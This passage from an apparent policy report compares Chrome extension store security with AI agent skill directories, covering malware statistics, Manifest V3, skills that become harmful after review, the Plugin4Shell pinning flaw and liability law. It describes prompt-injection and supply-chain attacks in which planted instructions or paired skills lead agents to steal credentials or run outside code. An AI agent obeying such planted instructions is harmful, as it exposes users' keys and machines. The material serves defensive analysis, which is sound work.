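Google later removed about 4% of all these extensions as malware. The total of 346 million users counts someone with two bad extensions twice, and a "user" is a copy of Chrome that contacted Google's update servers during the previous week. User numbers are also uneven, so the averages don't describe a typical extension. Most extensions have fewer than 100 users, but a quarter of the malware extensions had more than 5,000.

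The malware extensions stayed in the store for an average of 380 days between their last update and their removal, and versions with a known security flaw stayed for 1,248 days. One malware extension, TeleApp, lasted more than eight years. Hsu and colleagues treat these times as minimums because an extension might have had the problem before its last update. But some of the times could be overestimates, because an extension that downloaded its code from a server could have turned malicious years after its last update, and the store's records wouldn't show when.

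Ratings did not help users spot malware. Among malware extensions that had a rating, the median was 4.997 out of 5, practically the same as for extensions with no known problem. People evidently rated how well an extension worked, and an extension that steals passwords can still work well as a calculator.

For *Did I Vet You Before?*, Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024) collected 366,617 extensions over four years, along with the labels Google attached to extensions when it removed them. They estimated that malware stayed in the store for a median of 282 days and extensions that violated policy for 743 days. At most 13% of the rule-breaking extensions left within a month.

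Some of the delay looks avoidable. A platform can remove every copy of a bad listing, but Google doesn't seem to have done this consistently. Moreno and colleagues found that 86% of the rule-breaking extensions closely resembled ones the store had already dealt with. Hsu and colleagues describe nine screenshot tools that shared the same background code. Google removed three of them for policy violations on separate dates over two months, though none had changed in that time. One developer had 1,041 extensions removed for malware and still had 434 in the store.

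Many of the removed extensions were junk. In the largest groups of similar rule-breaking extensions, 83% displayed wallpaper when the user opened a new tab. Moreno and colleagues also found nearly identical extensions that Google had labelled as malware in some cases and as minor policy violations in others, with no meaningful difference in behaviour. Malware counts based on Google's labels are therefore less precise than they appear.

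Malicious developers also seem to have adapted to the review rules. An extension that requests access to every website gets closer scrutiny. Hsu and colleagues found that malware extensions often listed many separate Google addresses instead, and they suspect the developers did this to avoid the extra review. A quarter of the malware extensions listed at least 198 addresses.

Antivirus engines caught very few malicious browser extensions. When Moreno and colleagues looked up 5,647 extensions that Google had labelled malware, VirusTotal had no record of 95% of them, and engines had detected only about 1%. VirusTotal did much better on known malicious skills, most of which installed ordinary malware. It could do much worse if attackers on skill directories switch to quieter methods such as tracking.

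Both studies ended before Chrome finished moving to Manifest V3, so neither can show how much safer the store is now. Moreno and colleagues found that 40% of the malware extensions already used V3, which shows that attackers could work within the new rules. The figure doesn't measure how much harm the rules prevented, because new public extensions had to use V3 from January 2022.

### The Great Suspender, Cyberhaven and Urban VPN

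One commenter on Mozilla's 2017 announcement correctly predicted that attackers would steal developers' accounts and that developers would sell their extensions to companies that changed them.

The Great Suspender saved memory by pausing unused browser tabs. Its developer sold it in 2020, and the buyer got its users, its name and its years of good reviews. The new owner then sent users an update with malicious code. Google removed the extension in February 2021, when it had about two million users. The new version could also run scripts from an outside server. Manifest V3 now forbids that, but it doesn't stop a new owner from putting malicious code in the package itself.

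In December 2024, attackers took over the store account of Cyberhaven, which sells software that keeps company data from leaking, and published a malicious version of its extension. The attack was one of the cases behind *A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025* (2025). Cyberhaven said the store's review had approved the update. It also said the employee whose access the attackers used had two-step verification, but had been tricked into authorising a malicious app, which did not trigger the extra step. The 2018 requirement was a sensible way to protect the login, but it didn't cover everything a logged-in developer could approve.

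Urban VPN Proxy was a free privacy tool with more than six million Chrome users. Koi, the company that audited ClawHub, reported in December 2025 that the extension had been collecting people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots since an update that July. People who had already installed the extension got the update automatically. It also carried Google's Featured badge, which many users would take as a sign that someone had reviewed its privacy practices.

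Google awarded the badge mainly for good design and technical practice, and has withdrawn it for reasons unrelated to honesty. In June 2024, extensions lost it for still using the old manifest, according to Google's *Manifest V2 phase-out begins*. Extensions other than Urban VPN have also shared AI chats. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) cites an audit by Vekaria and colleagues that found AI browser extensions sending prompts and web page contents to outside trackers.

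### The dispute over Manifest V3

The dispute over Manifest V3 is about its changes to how extensions block ads and trackers. Almost nobody objects to its ban on remote code.

Under the old system, Chrome could show an extension each request before sending it, and the extension could examine, alter or cancel it. Under Manifest V3, the extension gives Chrome a list of rules in advance and Chrome applies them. Google argues that the old method slowed browsing and weakened users' privacy, since all their traffic passed through the extension. An ad blocker that only supplies rules doesn't need to see that traffic, so someone who hijacked it would have less to steal.

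The EFF makes a tracker blocker called Privacy Badger, so it had both expertise and a stake in the argument. EFF (2019) was responding to a leak in which extensions had collected the browsing histories of more than four million people. Google had pointed to V3 as part of the solution. The EFF replied that extensions could still watch requests and read pages, and would lose only the power to block or alter requests as they happened. An extension can spy on users without blocking anything. The EFF supported the ban on remote code and asked Google to review popular extensions properly instead of limiting the useful ones.

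A Firefox manager said at a conference in 2020 that people who make malicious add-ons mostly want to collect data, which their add-ons can do without being able to block web requests (quoted in EFF, 2021). The EFF also cites a study which found that privacy extensions make browsing faster because the browser loads fewer ads and trackers.

This makes Google's security argument for the blocking change weak. Google also had an obvious reason to want the change, because it earns much of its money from advertising. The EFF noted that Google's trackers were on 75% of the million most popular websites. Giorgio Maone, who wrote the security extension NoScript, called V3 "a huge step backwards, and a poorly justified one". Andrey Meshkov of the ad blocker AdGuard predicted that V3 would cripple some extensions and end others.

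Google then paused the change to deal with developers' complaints, and raised the limits to 330,000 rules in the package plus 30,000 that an extension can add later. By the time it resumed, Meshkov was "very hopeful" about the new platform, according to Li's *Resuming the transition to Manifest V3*. Li works for Google and presumably chose a favorable quote, but Meshkov had been a prominent critic.

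The worst predictions about ad blocking haven't come true. *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) compared old and new versions of four popular ad blockers on real websites and found no statistically significant loss in how well they blocked ads or trackers. That is good evidence about ordinary ad blocking, but not about tools that let users write their own complicated rules. The full version of uBlock Origin, a favourite of such users, no longer works in Chrome. The Next Web's *Google is about to disable uBlock Origin* reported that Chrome 150, due on 30 June 2026, would remove the last hidden setting that could keep it running. As *Agentic AI* (2026) points out, the only way to keep using it now is to switch browsers.

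Google had a good security reason to ban remote code in V3 and a commercial interest in limiting blocking, and developers couldn't accept one change without the other. No public evidence shows that Google designed V3 to protect its advertising business, but it could have avoided much of the suspicion by introducing the remote code ban separately, years earlier. OpenAI invites similar suspicion when it combines safety rules for plugins with a rule against duplicating its own products' features.

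### What carries over to skills

The ban on remote code is the hardest of these policies to copy. Chrome can enforce it because browsers distinguish code from data. Google's *Deal with remote hosted code violations* defines remote code as anything the browser executes from outside the package, and excludes data. Google's *Additional Requirements for Manifest V3* allows an extension to download settings from a server as long as all the logic that uses them is in the package. A reviewer can then work out everything the extension might do.

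Under Chrome's definition, a page of text that a skill downloads is data, but the agent may follow instructions in it. A directory could require all of a skill's instructions to be in the skill's folder, and the host could treat anything fetched later as information only. That is worth doing, but the host would be relying on the model to distinguish instructions from information, which models don't do reliably. Banning all outside text would be safer, but it would also rule out a skill that checks train times.

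The ban on obfuscated code applies easily to a skill's scripts. It helps less with the written instructions, because a reviewer can read every word and still not know what an agent will do. Browser permissions reduce the same uncertainty about extensions. Hsu and colleagues found a harmless extension that had the same code as a malicious one but lacked two permissions, so the malicious part couldn't run. A skill's text has no enforced permission list to stop an agent from following a dangerous instruction.

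Google can also review small changes to a Chrome extension much faster than it could review changes to a skill. If a developer changes only an ad blocker's list of safe blocking rules, Google approves the update within minutes, because software can confirm that nothing else has changed and that the new rules can only do a few harmless things. In a skill, changing "ask before sending" to "send" is a small edit, but it stops the agent from asking the user. A directory could offer quick approval for changes to a skill's reference data, such as a table of tax rates, but it should review any change to the instructions as if the skill were new.

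Mozilla's signing requirement is easier to adopt, since a host could refuse unsigned skills. But people also write skills for themselves, often with the agent's help, and Mozilla's experience suggests they would resent having to submit them for signing. A host could let users approve their own skills on the machine where they wrote them.

Any such exception needs protection from the agent itself. Malware moved Chrome users to the developer version because the rule didn't apply there, and Mozilla left out an off switch because an installer could have used it. An agent that can edit files could similarly change its host's settings, perhaps because a hostile skill told it to. The approval should therefore be stored where the agent can't change it, such as in a setting that needs the computer's administrator password.

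Directories can adopt the account rules immediately. They could require two-step verification, limit which outside apps can publish on a developer's behalf, and tell users when a popular skill changes owners. These rules apply whether a skill is written in prose or code. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) also advises directories to state exactly what a review establishes. The Urban VPN case is a good reason to follow that advice, since a scan alone doesn't justify calling a skill vetted.

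Google could also impose its rules because Chrome had about two-thirds of the desktop browser market, and developers who refused would lose most of their users. Edge is built on the same underlying software as Chrome, so it was fairly natural for Microsoft to follow. Agent hosts share a skill format but mostly don't share the software that loads skills, so each host maker would have to build its own checks. A developer who dislikes one host's rules can also tell people to use another host.

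## Extensions that turn harmful after they are checked

A reviewer may read a skill on Monday, a user may install it on Thursday, and an agent may then use it for a year. The review doesn't cover changes made after Monday. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Even a careful reviewer can't find an attack that the attacker hasn't added yet.

The risk that an extension turns harmful after it is checked weakens the case for relying on a single check, whether by a directory before listing or by a user before installing. It strengthens the case for vetting by the agent host and the model, which are still present when the agent acts. People who favour platforms can reply that a directory can keep scanning its listings and withdraw any extension that becomes harmful, but the strength of that reply depends on what changed.

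In the earlier example, a check that caught half of the malicious skills left one skill in 600 malicious. Suppose that one harmless skill in 1,000 turns harmful each month. After two months, these skills would outnumber the malicious ones that the check missed, and a more careful first check wouldn't have caught any of them. The monthly rate is invented, but even a low rate adds up when people keep software for years.

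### Content outside the folder

Many skills send the agent to a web page for documentation or current data. The author, or whoever controls the page, can change it without editing the skill.

Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports on a June 2026 test by the security company AIR. AIR distributed a skill for making landing pages through a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram ad. Every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, marked the skill as safe. The skill's folder contained no malicious code, but the skill relied on a web page that AIR could rewrite after the scan. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. By design, it did no harm and collected only users' email addresses.

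AIR sells products that protect companies from bad extensions, so it benefits from reporting an alarming number of affected agents. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, looked for outside confirmation and found the request to add the skill, the review it received and the file itself on GitHub. The file was still public in September, three months after AIR published its account. These findings confirm that the skill existed and got through a review, but not that it reached 26,000 agents. In a later report, *Plugin4Shell*, AIR writes that it "seized control" of those agents, which is strong wording for a test that collected email addresses.

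The evidence for the weakness is stronger than the evidence for the number. Three days after AIR published, Mozilla's 0DIN security team demonstrated a similar weakness with Claude Code. According to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*, routine setup of a clean-looking GitHub repository could lead the agent to fetch and run outside code that gave an attacker access to the developer's machine.

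Skills written in good faith have this weakness too. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied flaws that well-meaning authors leave behind, screening all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026. They also ran 200 of the flagged skills with a live agent, after planting hostile instructions in outside content the agent would read. The agent carried out the planted command with 48.5% of the skills. In almost all of those cases it did so before the skill had started, and only 5.0% of the 200 involved a flaw in the skill itself. A directory that made authors fix their code would therefore have prevented few of these attacks. Li and colleagues want the makers of agent hosts to change how agents pass information to skills.

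A directory can fetch the linked pages when it scans a skill, and again later, but each fetch shows only what the page contained at that moment. The host has access to the content the agent received, and the model can judge whether that content fits the user's request. An employer might notice a connection to an unfamiliar address. The user probably sees only the finished landing page.

An MCP server that runs on its developer's machine is even harder to check, because it could answer several requests normally and then start returning something harmful without any new file for a scanner to read. Researchers showed that a developer can do this when they changed an Alexa skill's server code after Amazon had approved it. OpenAI's daily scans could catch a new or rewritten tool, but might miss one that keeps its description and changes its answers.

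### A new owner

Skills can change hands as the browser extension The Great Suspender did, and sometimes the original developer hasn't agreed to it.

AIR reports that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through the takeover of the repositories behind them. It puts the number of affected agents at 134,000, or about 145 per skill. These too are a security vendor's own figures, and an affected agent did not necessarily have anything stolen from it. But this kind of attack is plausible because many directories depend on files they don't store.

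A change of repository owner usually appears first on the code-hosting site. A directory that only links to the repository has to check that site for a new owner, or it may keep showing the old reputation beside the new owner's files. A directory that stores its own copies is better protected, because the files it distributes stay the same until somebody publishes a new version there. Either kind of directory could record who owned a skill when it was reviewed and suspend new installations when the owner changes.

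This wouldn't catch a developer who sells the whole account, including the password. The buyer would look like the same developer releasing an update, so someone has to check the update itself.

### Clones that turned malicious

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign that the security company Zenity found on skills.sh, the directory run by the cloud company Vercel. The attackers planned from the start to make their skills harmful later. They copied existing skills under similar names and at first made no harmful changes. Once the copies had a good number of downloads, the attackers added instructions to steal login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords.

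One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs by August 2026. That figure includes repeat installs, so it isn't a count of people, and Zenity couldn't say how many people had fallen victim. Some of the installs presumably came before the malicious change and never received it. The case is still a strong argument against treating downloads as a sign of safety, because the attackers waited for downloads to build up before making the change.

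The platform had the best chance of noticing the problem. It could see that a new listing closely matched an old one under a slightly different name, and later that an update made a text formatter, for example, request cloud credentials. A user who read every line of the copy when installing it would have found nothing wrong, because it became harmful only with the later update.

Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity identified, but TechRadar reports that people who had already installed them still had to delete them by hand. Many of those people probably never heard of the campaign. A host could disable such a skill the next time it starts, as Mozilla does with bad Firefox extensions, but only if the directory sends the host a notice of each removal.

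### Harmless skills that do harm together

A skill can become harmful without changing if another skill is installed beside it. For example, one skill might load a project's settings, including its access keys, so that the agent can use them. Another might send whatever it receives to an outside address. Each is useful and does what its description says, but an agent that uses both in one task could send the keys to a stranger.

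In *Runaway Reaction*, published in October 2026, Zhou, Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 4,000 public skills from ClawHub and another directory, SkillHub. They chose eight harms, including stealing credentials, leaving a backdoor and destroying files. For each harm, they picked 70 pairs of skills that together had the necessary capabilities, though neither skill had all of them. They ran the 560 pairs in OpenClaw inside a sandbox and counted a harm only if it actually occurred there, whatever the agent said.

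They also tried pairs of skills chosen at random, pairs chosen because their subject matched the harm, and pairs in which they had edited both skills to work together more readily. Some requests were ordinary, and others hinted at how the skills might connect.

| Pairs | Request | Harm with unmodified skills | Harm after editing both skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary | Ordinary | 17.0% | 52.3% |
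| Related by subject | Ordinary | 7.1% | 14.1% |
| Random | Ordinary | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| Complementary | Hinting, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27.9% | 73.8% |
| Complementary | Hinting, with GPT-4o-mini | 9.7% | 32.1% |

Three scanners that examined skills one at a time each passed about 98% of the unmodified skills. They still passed between 92% and 97% of the skills after they were edited.

The researchers played an attacker who chooses both skills and writes the request, so these rates don't mean that 17% of people with two skills are at risk. A real attacker would have to get somebody to install both skills and then give the agent a task that uses them together. The random pairs are closer to what might happen by accident, but the researchers ran those together on purpose too. Another limitation is that GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024.

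The results for edited skills are more worrying. An attacker could publish two skills that both look harmless, and a directory that scans them separately would probably list both.

To explain why scanners miss this, Zhou and colleagues count the ordered sequences an agent can make from a skill's capabilities, using each capability at most once. A skill with three capabilities has 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 sequences. Two such skills with no capabilities in common have 30 sequences when examined separately, but 1,956 when their six capabilities are combined. Most of the extra 1,926 are harmless or pointless, but a scanner that reads one skill at a time doesn't consider any of them. If the combination is safe, each skill must be safe too, but two skills that are each safe can still be unsafe together.

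A directory can't realistically test every combination. A set of n skills has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 65,000 skills make about 2.1 billion. At one cent per pair, roughly what Holzbauer and colleagues' check cost per skill, testing them all would cost $21 million, not counting groups of three. Someone with 20 skills has only 190 pairs, which would cost $1.90 to test. The host already has the list of the user's skills, so it can run this check far more cheaply than the platform and without sharing the list with anyone else. An employer with a list of approved extensions could also test them as a set.

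### Four agents that didn't check the pin

Careful teams could already pin the version they had reviewed, which seemed a reliable defence against later changes in the repository. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), GitHub's documentation for Copilot described a pinned installation as immune to such changes.

On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned version of a plugin but didn't confirm that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could get the host to install different code without the user clicking on anything, while the host still reported the reviewed version. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell.

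The attacker needed control of the repository, so a stranger couldn't replace just any plugin. But an attacker can get that control by stealing an account or becoming the repository's new owner, and pinning was supposed to protect people in both cases.

The mistake was in the host, and nobody else in the chain could properly repair it. The reviewer had read the right code, the directory had listed the right hash, and the user or employer had followed the advice. AIR says a directory could have blocked one form of the attack by accepting plugins only from certain code-hosting sites, but this would have excluded sites the agents officially support and wouldn't have protected Gemini CLI. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the host's repair as one line of code that compares the installed version with the pin and stops if they differ.

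Two of the four companies are known to have fixed the flaw. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179, released on 16 June, soon after AIR reported it. OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0, and AIR verified that fix on 12 August. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had released no fix for Copilot by 21 September, and Digital Matters found no sign of one in Copilot's change log six days later. Google said it wouldn't fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program, and had already moved consumer users to a replacement in June. People who still use Gemini CLI can therefore protect themselves only by switching to another program or avoiding plugins from repositories they don't control.

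Users also depend on the host maker to tell them that they need to update. OpenAI mentioned the repair in its change log. Anthropic's release notes for 2.1.179 have nine entries, none about the pin, so an employer who reads release notes to decide which updates are urgent could reasonably have postponed this one. As of 18 September, the flaw had no entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and none of the four companies had published an advisory.

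AIR had a commercial interest in this finding too, and it says customers of its own marketplace weren't affected. But OpenAI's change log lists a fix, which is good evidence that the flaw was real.

### What the remedies cost

A directory could repeat its scan every day for about $12,400 a year, at the $34 that Etteib and colleagues estimated for their large scan. A harmful update would then go unscanned for 12 hours on average. Paying people to read the flags would cost much more. If a directory gets 2,000 new versions a day and its scanner wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, people have about 100 false alarms to read, which takes 33 hours of work every day. Repeated scans would work well against Zenity's clones. But they wouldn't have helped much with AIR's skill, whose files didn't need to change, unless the scanner also followed the links.

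Verified pinning means that the host compares the installed files with the reviewed version every time and loads them only if they match. The comparison takes almost no effort, and most of the work is in reviewing updates. If a company has 40 skills that each change once a month, reviewing the 480 updates a year takes 120 to 240 hours at the usual 15 to 30 minutes each. Reading only the changes would be faster, but a reviewer still has to consider how a small change affects the rest of the skill.

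Pinning also delays security fixes. Li and colleagues found that 49.6% of the ClawHub skills whose software libraries they could identify used a library version with a known flaw. But 78.3% of those skills already had the flaw when their authors published them, and authors rarely repaired it afterwards, so pinning would seldom have delayed a fix. The agent's input could reach the faulty part of the library in only 3.0% of the affected skills.

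Flaws in a skill's own code are more urgent. Li and colleagues confirmed 315 skills in which an agent's input could reach code that runs commands, and they exploited 21 of the 22 they tried in a sandbox. An employer should therefore review an author's fix for that kind of flaw the same day, but can leave most library updates until the next regular review. Pinning a skill also doesn't always freeze the libraries it uses. If the skill names a library without giving a version, two people who install the same pinned skill a month apart may get different code.

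With renewed consent, the host asks the user again when something important changes, such as the owner or the access a skill needs. OpenAI took a small step toward this in August by making permission changes more visible in Codex (*Codex CLI v0.146.1 Least-Privilege Runtime*, 2026). Each prompt takes some of the user's attention. If the host asked about every update, somebody with 20 skills that each update monthly would get 240 more prompts a year, and Anthropic's testers showed how little care people take with prompts. Asking only about new owners and wider access would be much better, but it would still miss an update that makes the agent act without asking, because the skill needs no new access for that. It would also miss changes to outside pages, since the skill's version stays the same.

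Run-time limits apply no matter when an extension changed. A rule that each access key may be sent only to its own service would stop key theft by skills like AIR's, by Zenity's clones, and by the pair that loads settings and sends them away. eWeek argues that agents with broad access need controls on files, commands, network connections and secrets as well as code review. Run-time limits are easier to apply to agents than Chrome's ban on remote code, but they take time to set up and sometimes block legitimate work, as with the email skill.

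Employers are getting more ways to prevent and detect harmful extensions. In November 2026, GitHub added a setting that makes all Copilot skills, MCP servers and other extensions come through plugins, and another that sends records of agents' activity to Microsoft's Agent 365, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*. A single route makes extensions easier to control, but also makes it more important for Copilot to verify its pins. The records could help an employer find which machines used a bad skill, though the skill may already have sent out passwords by then.

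For most people, verified pins and run-time limits applied by the host look like the best value, because the host maker can build them once and turn them on by default. Directories should still rescan what they list, since they can stop a bad update before anyone else installs it. Which party can see the problem depends on the kind of change:

| Harm after the check | Platform | Agent host and model | User or employer |
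|---|---|---|---|
| A page outside the skill changes | Only if it fetches the page again | Yes, when the agent reads the page | An employer may see unusual traffic |
| An MCP server on its developer's machine changes its behaviour | New tools or descriptions, but rarely changed answers | Yes, as each answer arrives | Only if the results look odd |
| A repository changes hands | Yes, if it tracks owners | Only if the directory passes on the news | Only if somebody tells them |
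| An update adds malicious instructions | Yes, by comparing versions | Yes, before loading the update | An employer that reviews updates |
| The host installs code that doesn't match the pin | No | Yes, and only the host maker can fully repair it | Only by comparing the installed files with the reviewed copy |
| Harmless skills do harm together | Rarely, because it doesn't know what each user combines | Yes, before loading them or while they run | An employer that tests its approved skills together |

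## Who is liable when an extension does harm

A party that could have caught a harmful extension doesn't necessarily have to pay for the harm. Suppose Dana installs a free skill that sorts receipts. The directory that lists it scanned it and found nothing wrong. The skill steals the passwords her agent can reach, and somebody uses them to take $8,000 from her savings account. The skill's author signed up with a throwaway email address, and nobody can trace them.

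The thief owes Dana the money, but she can't find the thief to sue. She could instead try to recover it from the platform, the host's maker, the model's developer or her employer. Her case is invented but realistic. The OECD's *Malicious AI Agent Skills Turn OpenClaw Into Malware Delivery Platform* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classes the malicious ClawHub skills as a cause of direct harm.

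As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on harm from an agent extension, and the year's best-known lawsuits over AI agents concern other issues. Most of this section is therefore prediction based on related cases, and the answers differ between Europe and the United States.

### What the contracts say

Developers who submit software to Anthropic's directories agree to indemnify the company, meaning they cover any claims that arise from their software or from users' interactions with it. If Dana won $8,000 from Anthropic over a listed skill, Anthropic could demand that amount from the skill's author. Anthropic isn't obliged to monitor listed software, but it may test any of it at any time and remove it for any reason. Anthropic doesn't negotiate these terms for ordinary listings.

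OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) similarly make developers solely responsible for their apps and require them to defend and indemnify OpenAI, which has no obligation to monitor the apps. The terms also limit OpenAI's liability to a developer to $100. They cover apps that connect to an outside service, so it isn't clear whether they apply to a plugin made only of skills, although OpenAI's directory guidelines cover both.

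An indemnity only settles whether the platform or the developer pays. It gives Dana nothing, and it's worthless to the platform if the developer has vanished. It works best against established companies with money, but they are the developers least likely to steal passwords.

Users accept terms too. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, describe third-party apps as "not developed or verified by OpenAI", even though its process for them includes identity checks, test cases and a video. Under the terms, people use these apps at their own risk and are responsible for what OpenAI's agentic features do on their behalf, including any payments. Anthropic asks users of custom connectors to review the permissions carefully and watch for unexpected behaviour.

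Under these terms, Dana bears the loss. But the law in both Europe and the US overrides some of them, so a company can't always escape liability by disclaiming it.

### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires a manufacturer to compensate people harmed by its defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. Software counts as a product, and no contract can exclude the liability. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Older versions of a program stay under the 1985 rules, but an update that substantially changes the program makes it a new product.

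The maker of a commercial agent host is therefore a manufacturer. So is the developer of an AI system, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). It is less clear whether Dana's skill is a product. The preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book or "the mere source code of software". A skill made only of written instructions looks like a short e-book, but it works like a program once an agent follows it. A court could reasonably rule either way, which matters because most of the harmful material in malicious skills is in the prose.

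The directive also doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Software doesn't qualify just because it is free, since a company can give it away for business reasons, and supplying it in exchange for personal data usually counts as commercial. If a company builds a skill that a hobbyist shared on GitHub into a product it sells, the hobbyist isn't liable under the directive for the skill's defects, but the company can be.

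That rule matters for host makers, who are liable for defective components that they integrate or consent to. Merely making it possible to add a component or recommending certain brands doesn't count as consent. But the preamble gives the example of a television sold as including a video app that the buyer has to download from another company, and the television's maker is also liable for that app. A host maker probably isn't liable for a skill just because its host can load any folder, but it may be if it advertises "thousands of skills built in".

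Dana could also argue that the host itself was defective because it let a receipt sorter read her bank password. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, taking into account the other products people will foreseeably use with it. Warnings don't cure a defect. The maker also can't reduce its liability by blaming the thief, since the directive addresses cases where an outsider exploits a security weakness. A maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be hard to argue about prompt injection, which researchers have been writing about for years.

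Proving the claim would also be easier than usual. Once Dana had made a plausible case, a court could order the host's maker to hand over relevant records, and would presume a defect if the maker refused.

The directive covers only death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that Dana doesn't use for work. Its preamble excludes "pure economic loss", meaning financial loss that doesn't result from injury or damage, and treats leaked data separately from destroyed data. The directive therefore probably doesn't cover stolen passwords or an emptied savings account, the kinds of harm that malicious skills are most often designed to cause. If the skill had deleted her family photos, Dana could claim the cost of restoring them. National laws on negligence and contract still apply, but they differ between countries.

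### When a European directory has to pay

Under the directive, a platform that only connects buyers and sellers is liable in fewer cases than a manufacturer. It can be liable only if consumers use it to make contracts with traders and it presents the product so that an average consumer would think the product came from the platform or someone it controls. Even then, the platform can avoid liability by naming a responsible business in the EU within a month of the victim's request.

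A platform that lists an untraceable author can't name anybody, so in a case like Dana's its liability depends on the earlier conditions. A ClawHub listing under a stranger's username doesn't look like OpenClaw's own product, but a skill with a "Verified" badge, installed from a menu inside the host, might look like the host maker's. It's also doubtful that downloading a free skill from an anonymous person counts as a contract with a trader. The directive's limits on damage apply to platforms too.

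The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, protects directories further. A company that stores other people's content isn't liable for it unless the company knows the content is illegal, or knows facts that make this obvious, and fails to remove it promptly. Companies don't have to monitor everything they store, and they don't lose the protection by voluntarily looking for illegal content. ClawHub would therefore have a much weaker defence for a skill somebody had reported last week than for one nobody had noticed. The protection covers storage, so it's less certain how it applies to a directory that only links to files elsewhere.

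The same act requires online marketplaces to collect a trader's name, address, contact details and identity document before the trader can sell to consumers, and to make best efforts to check that the information is reliable. Small companies are exempt. A marketplace that learns it has carried an illegal product must also warn the people who bought it in the previous six months, which would have helped the people who still had Zenity's clones on their machines. These duties only cover traders, so they may not apply to a directory of free skills.

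If they do apply, they may be Dana's best chance of compensation in Europe. The act lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a platform's breach of its duties, not only for physical damage. Dana would have to show that the directory skipped a check it was required to make, and that a proper check would have kept the thief out.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of digital products sold in the EU. Manufacturers must take care that components from other companies or open-source projects don't weaken their products. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. On the timetable the EU adopted in 2024, most other duties, including the one on components, apply from 11 December 2027. A skill that comes with the host is clearly a component, but one that Dana adds later probably isn't.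 Even then, the Act still covers weaknesses in the host itself.

Breaches of the act can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. None of that money would go to Dana. But the act could help people whose files an extension destroyed, because a claimant who shows that a product broke a mandatory safety rule doesn't have to prove separately that it was defective.

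### Negligence and its formula

Most American claims would start with negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand put this into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution and

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is its size. Since few precautions remove a risk entirely, P is best read as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

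In the earlier example of a skill with 1,000 installers, a 20-minute check cost the platform $20 and cut the expected harm from $5,000 to $2,500. A platform that skips a $20 check that would prevent $2,500 in expected harm looks careless. Suppose a two-hour investigation costing $120 would catch half of the malicious skills that the first check missed. It would prevent another $1,250 in expected harm for that skill, but only $12.50 for a skill with ten installers. So reasonable care requires the investigation only for the popular skill.

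The formula also supports some claims against host makers. Fixing Plugin4Shell took one line of code, so B was tiny, while the flaw put the users of four popular agents at risk. A maker that knew about it and left it open would have trouble defending itself. A claim that a maker should have sandboxed extensions by default would be harder to win, because B includes the loss of all the useful skills that would stop working. A claim against the model's developer would be harder still. Dana would have to show that a reasonable amount of extra training would have made the model refuse, and nobody yet knows how much training that takes.

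The thief's crime wouldn't necessarily free the host maker from liability, because a crime doesn't excuse a careless party that should have guarded against exactly that danger. After ClawHavoc, password theft by a skill is foreseeable. The bigger obstacle is that American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, which the European directive doesn't cover either. Dana would have a better case if the agent had physically damaged her home.

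### The fake wallet apps

A platform has a stronger defence. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, nobody may treat an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The closest case to Dana's is *Diep v. Apple, Inc.* (2024), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a cryptocurrency app called Toast Plus.

Hadona Diep downloaded Toast Plus from Apple's App Store in March 2021, believing it was a version of a genuine cryptocurrency wallet, and entered her private key. She lost about $5,000, and another victim, Ryumei Nagao, lost about $500,000, according to *Ninth Circuit Does More Ninth Circuit Things* (Goldman, 2024). They sued Apple for negligence and under several computer crime, privacy and consumer laws.

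The court ruled that Section 230 barred the negligence claim, because approving an app, monitoring it and failing to remove it are all decisions about publishing someone else's content. But the claims about Apple's own statements, such as its description of the App Store as "a safe and trusted place", could continue because Apple wrote those statements itself. The court said Apple's terms might protect it against claims for breach of warranty or for some wrongs by others, but that it "cannot disclaim liability for its own false, misleading, or fraudulent statements". The court allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite their complaint and expressed no view on whether they should win. The decision isn't binding precedent.

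Several technology industry groups supported Apple. The Chamber of Progress' *Motion for Leave to File Amici Curiae Brief* shows that the EFF did too, although it had sided with Epic against Apple's control of the iPhone.

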